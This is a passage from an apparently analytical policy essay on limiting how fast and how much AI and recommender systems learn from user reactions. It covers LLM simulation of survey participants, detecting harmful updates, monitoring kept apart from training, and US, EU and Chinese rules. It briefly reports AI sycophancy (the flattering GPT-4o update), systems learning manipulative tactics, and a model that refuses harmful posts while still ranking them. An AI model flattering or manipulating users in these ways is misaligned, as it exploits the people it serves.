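Old logs are most useful for choosing among things a system has already shown. Li and colleagues used a simple form of off-policy evaluation to test their bandit on Yahoo's randomised log. With a large log of this kind, a company could compare thousands of targeting rules without showing anything to anyone. But the log would become less reliable as tastes changed, and the more often the company searched the same records, the more likely it would be to choose a rule that had scored well by chance.

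### Buying or pooling data

A company could also pay people to react, as the British researchers did to train their reward model for persuasion. Hewitt and colleagues assumed a price of $2.50 per participant for tests of campaign ads. At that price, 100,000 participants would cost $250,000. A limit that covered only a product's own users would not prevent this.

Pooled data from other organisations' experiments can also help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained language models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, which improved predictions for studies outside the training data.

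But lessons from one experiment may not carry over to another. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, trained four models on 87,680 records from eight vaccination experiments and six surveys. The models then predicted how much a payment of 200 Swedish kronor would raise COVID-19 vaccination in a Swedish trial. The four predictions were 45, 20, 8 and −5 percentage points. The effect was 4.7 points in the part of the trial that the researchers had set aside for checking.

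### Simulating people

Simulating people with a language model is the most flexible replacement for lost feedback. A company describes a person to the model, shows it a message and asks how that person would respond. The company can repeat this as often as it likes without involving anyone real.

The most encouraging results come from survey experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American experiments. Its predictions of 476 effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results and were at least as good as human forecasters'. *Nature* has since published a version of the study. In an article about it, Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, notes that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones.

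The *Nature* study also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Bickley warns that a model could refuse to write such posts but still help someone choose the most effective ones.

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in group decisions. In three foreign-policy experiments, the simulated participants responded in the same direction as real people, but the size of an effect could be wrong.

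Simulations are less reliable for interactions, where an effect depends on a second factor such as the kind of person involved. *The AI interviewer* cites an attempt to repeat 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, which reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A system that targets people relies on interactions, because it looks for messages that work on some people and not on others.

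Headline tests are also harder to simulate than the 0.85 correlation suggests, since the versions differ only slightly. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) used a language model to simulate reactions to Upworthy's headlines. The model's raw answers recovered only 39% of the effect on real readers. They closed the gap by calibrating the model, using past tests to learn what real reactions tend to accompany each simulated one. They warn that nobody can verify that this link holds for a new kind of change without testing it on people.

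### How good a simulator needs to be

A simulator that misjudges the size of effects may still rank headlines well enough to be useful. Let r be the correlation between the predicted and true click rates of the headlines in one test. If both follow bell curves, picking the headline with the highest prediction raises the click rate on average by

gain = r × c(k) × s

where, as before, s is the spread of the true click rates and c(k) grows with the number of headlines, k.

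In the earlier example, where s was 0.2 percentage points, splitting 100,000 people among 100 headlines gives measured click rates with an r of only 0.28, so the gain is 0.14 points. A simulator with the same r would give the same gain without testing on anyone. It could also compare 10,000 headlines instead of 100, which would raise the gain to 0.21 points, as much as a real test of ten headlines on 100,000 people.

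This is probably too optimistic. Unlike luck in a real test, a simulator's errors may follow a pattern, such as overrating sensational wording, and a search through 10,000 headlines would tend to pick the ones it overrates most. The 39% that Persson and colleagues found is about the size of the effect, so we can't infer r from it. But the calculation shows that even a mediocre simulator could replace much of the feedback from a noisy test.

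### Where simulations fail

Simulated answers can look realistic without showing what would change them. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three language models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate messages. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as standard regressions did, but their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 percentage points on average, twice the regressions' error.

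When Li and Ji chose the prompt that best matched individual answers, the error in the estimated effects rose in eight out of nine comparisons. All the models were worst at predicting what people did, as opposed to what they thought. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 among those simulated by GPT. Simulated participants seem to act on their beliefs more than real people do.

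A small amount of real feedback does not necessarily fix the problem. Batistoni and colleagues also trained their models on a pilot sample, a fifth of the Swedish trial. The models predicted vaccination rates well but reproduced the pilot's errors. In the pilot, the payment appeared to raise vaccination by 1.6 points, and models trained on the pilot alone predicted 1.6 to 2.8 points instead of 4.7. After the researchers allowed for chance, the models' errors across all the treatments were no smaller than those of a forecast that no treatment would have an effect.

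*Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) proposes also using simulations to supplement a small human test. In the Swedish trial, adding the models' predictions helped no more than adding 15% more participants, or about 250 people, would have. A simple regression on four questions about vaccines helped almost as much.

Individuals are even harder to simulate. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built "digital twins" of real people by giving a language model each person's answers to over 500 questions. In 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only 0.20. The twins were 74.8% accurate, but models given only basic facts such as age and income reached 74.6%, and random answers reached 62.9%. A whole set of twins estimated a group's average answer about as well as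 a sample of ten real people.

The same kind of twin had looked better in an earlier test, where it was 71.7% accurate, or about 88% as accurate as people are when repeating their own answers. But *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that such benchmarks do not show how much human data the twins can replace.

Most of these studies used models far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which may already avoid some of the failures. Other failures come from the data. For example, a pilot whose result is wrong by chance will mislead a better model too, unless the model has good reason to distrust the result.

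Companies that can choose between real and simulated users still value real ones. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor finds it much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer, and that training on real reactions avoids the errors of a simulated user. If a limit on feedback removed those reactions, simulations could probably preserve much of a system's general knowledge of what persuades people. They would be less able to replace knowledge of how a particular person reacts, which a system also needs to single out someone vulnerable.

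## What slower feedback would cost and who could require it

The main objection to a feedback limit is that the reactions a system learns from when it learns to influence people also reveal harm. A company can use simulated users to learn some of what real users would teach it about persuasion, but they are a poor way to find out that a new version is hurting someone. For that, the company needs prompt reactions from real people.

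### How delay adds to harm

The number of people a bad update harms is roughly

people harmed = people harmed per day × (days to detect + days to withdraw)

OpenAI took about four days to detect and withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o. If complaints had arrived 30 days later, it would have taken over a month.

Rare harms take longer to detect because the company needs more data. Suppose one chatbot conversation in 100,000 normally ends in serious harm, and an update doubles the rate. By the sample-size rule, the company needs about 2.4 million conversations with each version to detect the change. The conversations with the updated version will include about 24 extra cases of harm, whether they take hours or weeks to accumulate. The table shows how many more cases follow if the company takes a day to withdraw the update, and if it also has to wait 30 days for its data.

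| Extra cases of harm | Small trial (100,000 conversations a day) | Wide release (5 million a day) |
|---|---|---|
| While the evidence accumulates | 24, over 24 days | 24, over half a day |
| During a one-day withdrawal | 1 | 50 |
| During a 30-day wait for data | 30 | 1,500 |

A delay is therefore much less dangerous if the company also releases updates slowly. A cap on volume has a different drawback, because a test limited to 5,000 people per version, each having one conversation a day, would take 480 days to detect this harm.

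### Watching quickly and learning slowly

A company could try to separate the two uses of feedback. A safety team would see reactions at once, while the people and software that train and select new versions would get the same reactions a month later.

Clinical trials have long worked similarly. An independent committee sees the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping the trial, while the doctors running it usually do not know which treatment is doing better. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, stopped its trial of combined hormone therapy early after its monitoring board concluded that the risks, including breast cancer, exceeded the benefits.

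An AI company would need several safeguards to make this work.

- The training software cannot read recent reactions, and the company logs everyone who does.
- Before each release, the safety team chooses measures of harm, such as messages from people in crisis, and does not use measures of popularity.
- The team can pause a version or restore the previous one, but cannot choose among new candidates.
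- An outside auditor checks the access logs against the changes the company makes.

Some information would still reach the system, because withdrawing a version is a form of selection. If the team withdraws one update in ten, each decision carries about 0.47 bits, or less than 6 bits a year with monthly updates. The choice of measure matters more than this small number suggests, because a team that judged versions only by complaints would tend to keep the ones that flatter people.

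Staff could also undo the separation without touching the training data. Suppose a product manager sees on a dashboard that people chat longer when the model ends its replies with a question. The manager could add an instruction to end replies that way to the model's standing instructions the same afternoon. The company would then have learned from its users within a day, even if the model's training data were a month old.

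The company would therefore have to restrict who sees usage figures for each version and avoid tying pay to them. Finance staff and the engineers who plan computing capacity could work from combined totals for all versions. Staff would still read news coverage and talk to customers, so the separation could never be complete.

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it might let volunteers try some updates first. Both changes could help OpenAI catch harm sooner, but it could still train on ratings, and volunteers may be less vulnerable than other users.

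The separation can also slow repairs. If a model starts encouraging self-harm, engineers may need recent conversations to train it to stop. Cursor argues that getting data quickly helps correct a model that has gone too far. An exception for safety fixes would be sensible, but a company might apply it to any reply users disliked.

### Who would bear the other costs

Delays would worsen services most where content changes quickly, as in news. Caps on volume would most hurt people with unusual needs. If 1% of a chatbot's users speak a particular language, a random sample of a million reactions contains only about 10,000 from them. The company could reserve part of its allowance for such groups, but it would have less for everyone else.

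A cap could also protect companies that already have data. Suppose a rule allows every company a million new reactions a month, and an established company has 100 million stored. A newcomer would need more than eight years to collect that many. After the first year, the random error in its estimates would still be about three times the established company's. Old reactions become less useful as tastes change, so the real gap would probably be smaller, and a rule could reduce it further by requiring companies to delete old data. Without a cap, a company with a hundred times the traffic would keep collecting a hundred times as many reactions, so a cap could either help or hurt competition. Limits on detail may also hurt small companies, since small advertisers lost the most customers per dollar in Meta's experiment.

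A company that adopts a limit alone faces the drawbacks immediately, while any gain in users' trust comes later. Facebook's more selective notifications, for example, took a year to show a benefit. Companies may therefore hesitate to go first, even if they all prefer a slower pace. They would also find it hard to trust an agreement, because outsiders cannot tell from a chatbot's replies whether its training data is a day old or a month old.

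### Speed limits on stock exchanges

Stock exchanges have a similar problem with speed. When the price of a share index changes in Chicago, prices for the matching fund in New York are briefly out of date, and the fastest trader profits. Traders spent heavily on speed just to keep up with one another. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim (2015) found that the typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the profit per opportunity hardly changed.

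They proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held, for example, every tenth of a second. Each auction treats orders that arrive during the same interval alike, so traders compete on price. Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill (2022) later estimated from London data that races to trade first made up about 20% of trading in the largest British shares, and that ending them would reduce the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%.

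The American exchange IEX uses a speed bump instead, a coil of fibre-optic cable that delays orders by 350 microseconds. During the delay, its system can update certain orders before a fast trader can exploit their old prices. It matters who has to wait. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha delayed most orders but exempted some orders from traders who supply prices to others. Haoming Chen and colleagues found that those traders profited, while trading costs rose across the market.

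These results support applying a limit to all competitors at once, but they do not show that slower learning would be harmless. A trader who arrives first takes a profit that someone else would have had, whereas a news site that finds a clearer headline sooner takes at most some readers from its rivals, and those readers may benefit.

An exchange can enforce a delay because every order passes through it. Apple could similarly delay reports about ads because they passed through its phones. A chatbot company deals directly with the people using its own website, so a regulator would have to inspect the company's systems to enforce a delay.

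### Slower slot machines

British gambling rules slow the game for the player. Since October 2021, the Gambling Commission has required online slots to leave at least 2.5 seconds between the start of one spin and the next, which allows at most 1,440 spins an hour. It also banned autoplay, along with sounds and images that celebrate a return no larger than the stake. Most other online casino games have had a five-second minimum since January 2025.

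Andrew Harris and Mark Griffiths (2018) reviewed research on the speed of gambling. Players found faster games more exciting, and these games appealed particularly to people with gambling problems. Evidence on behaviour was less consistent, though faster games tended to lead to more bets and make it harder to stop. The Gambling Commission later reported that slots play had become less intense without a significant increase in stakes. But it had introduced several changes at once, so this does not show how much the 2.5-second minimum game length contributed.

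The operator still receives every result immediately. A thousand people playing at the maximum speed produce 1.44 million results an hour, plenty for testing which game keeps people playing. Delaying the operator's data would slow the operator's learning but not the games. On social media, the closest equivalents to a limit on game speed are limits on autoplay and on showing people their like counts. These might reduce compulsive use even if the platform learned as quickly as before.

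### What the law limits

The table shows which properties of feedback the main rules and proposals affected in December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Feedback it limits |
|---|---|---|
| US DETOUR Act | Not law | Volume, by requiring consent to experiments |
| Minnesota's disclosure law | Took effect in July 2025; challenged in court | None |
| Minnesota's law on children's accounts | Takes effect in July 2027 | Detail, in choosing what a child sees |
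| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Detail, for people who choose a feed without profiling |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | In force | None |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | Detail, in some advertising and pricing |
| China's rules on human-like AI | In force since July 2026 | Volume and detail, in training on sensitive information |

None of them requires a company to wait before using feedback or limits how often it updates its systems.

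### Consent and disclosure in the United States

9to5Mac (2019) reported on the first version of the DETOUR Act, which included controls on psychological experiments on users and cited Facebook's emotion study as background. A later version would have applied to platforms with more than 100 million active users. According to The Record, it would have barred them from dividing people into groups for behavioural experiments without consent. Bill text from Senator Warner's office also required an independent review board. A company that found it had obtained consent improperly would have had two business days to fix this, or else delete the data or end the experiment. The latest version seems to be the one Senator Warner's office (2023) announced in July, which lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

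A consent rule would reduce the number of people in A/B tests, including tests that look for harm. Google's study of ad blindness, for example, needed long experiments on ordinary users. People who agree to take part may also differ from those who refuse. It is less clear how the bill would have treated a recommender that learns from everyone's clicks without dividing people into groups.

Minnesota requires disclosure instead of consent. The Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) requires platforms to publish every product experiment on 1,000 or more users. They must also report how each version affected the viewing of content that users consider low quality or that goes against their stated preferences. These reports could reveal a change that raises clicks while giving people less of what they want.

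A company could avoid disclosure by keeping its tests just below the threshold, but it would learn little from each one. With 999 people split between two versions and a click rate of 5%, it could reliably detect only relative increases of about 78% or more. It would learn more by pooling many small tests, and the law has no rule on whether a pooled series counts as one experiment.

NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, sued the day before the law took effect. NetChoice (2025) argues that the law violates free speech and forces companies to reveal trade secrets. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* (2026) kept the disclosure rule and added protections for children aged 15 and under. From July 2027, large platforms may not use these children's personal information, such as their viewing history, to choose what they see. The platforms also may not show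 these children like counts or autoplay videos.

The new law does not stop a platform from training a shared model on children's reactions and showing all children whatever works on most of them. It also requires platforms to estimate users' ages from data they already hold, after 25 hours of use and again after 50, to find out whose feeds they may not personalise.

California has a similar law on "addictive feeds" for minors. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (5 August 2026), Davila refused to block the parts that TikTok, Meta and YouTube had challenged. An earlier challenge by NetChoice also largely failed. The privacy group EPIC, which supports the law, explains in *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* that the appeals court left open which algorithmic feeds count as protected speech. A feed that merely follows people's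 behaviour may get less protection than one that reflects a company's editorial choices. If courts accept that distinction, American lawmakers would be freer to limit feedback.

### Manipulative design in the European Union

EU law mainly regulates what companies show people, rather than what companies learn from them. The AI Act prohibits some manipulative AI systems that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The Digital Services Act bans manipulative interfaces on online platforms and requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. The Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines on protecting minors also advise platforms to prioritize what children say they want over how they behave. This affects which feedback a platform uses and might push a recommender away from content that children watch but do not like.

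The proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to all businesses that sell to consumers online. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the ban would cover designs that are "likely to deceive or manipulate", with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Because the test is a design's likely effect, the ban might apply to a tactic that an algorithm found without anyone intending it. The Commission could add to the list of banned designs, though an optimizing system can still find a new tactic faster than the Commission can ban it. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the power to extend the list in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*.

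Adults could also switch off features that encourage compulsive use, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Domínguez de Olazábal objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. People who have trouble stopping may be the least likely to find the setting. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after they enter into force.

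A separate proposal, the KIDS Act, would require companies to avoid designing chatbots for minors in ways likely to create emotional dependence. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) asks how a company could test for harm that may emerge only over time. The company would probably have to follow individual children's use for months, and a limit on feedback would restrict the detailed records this requires.

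### Consent to training in China

China's rules come closest to limiting what a chatbot company learns from its users. They cover AI companions and similar services that offer continuing emotional interaction. The December 2025 draft generally required companies to get separate consent before training on users' conversations. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* called this burdensome because nearly all Chinese consumer AI products trained on such data unless users opted out.

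The final version is weaker. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies need separate consent only for sensitive personal information in conversations, unless another law provides otherwise. People often tell a companion about their health, so the rule may still cover much of what would help a model exploit them. It would not usually cover a thumbs-up or the length of a chat, and the rules exclude work assistants and customer service.

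The rules also partly separate monitoring from training. When someone shows signs of suicidal intent, a company must respond promptly and notify a guardian or emergency contact, but it may not train on the sensitive parts of the conversation without consent. It must also avoid "excessively catering to users" or encouraging emotional dependence. Fines under the rules reach only about $30,000, though authorities can suspend a service and other laws may carry larger penalties.
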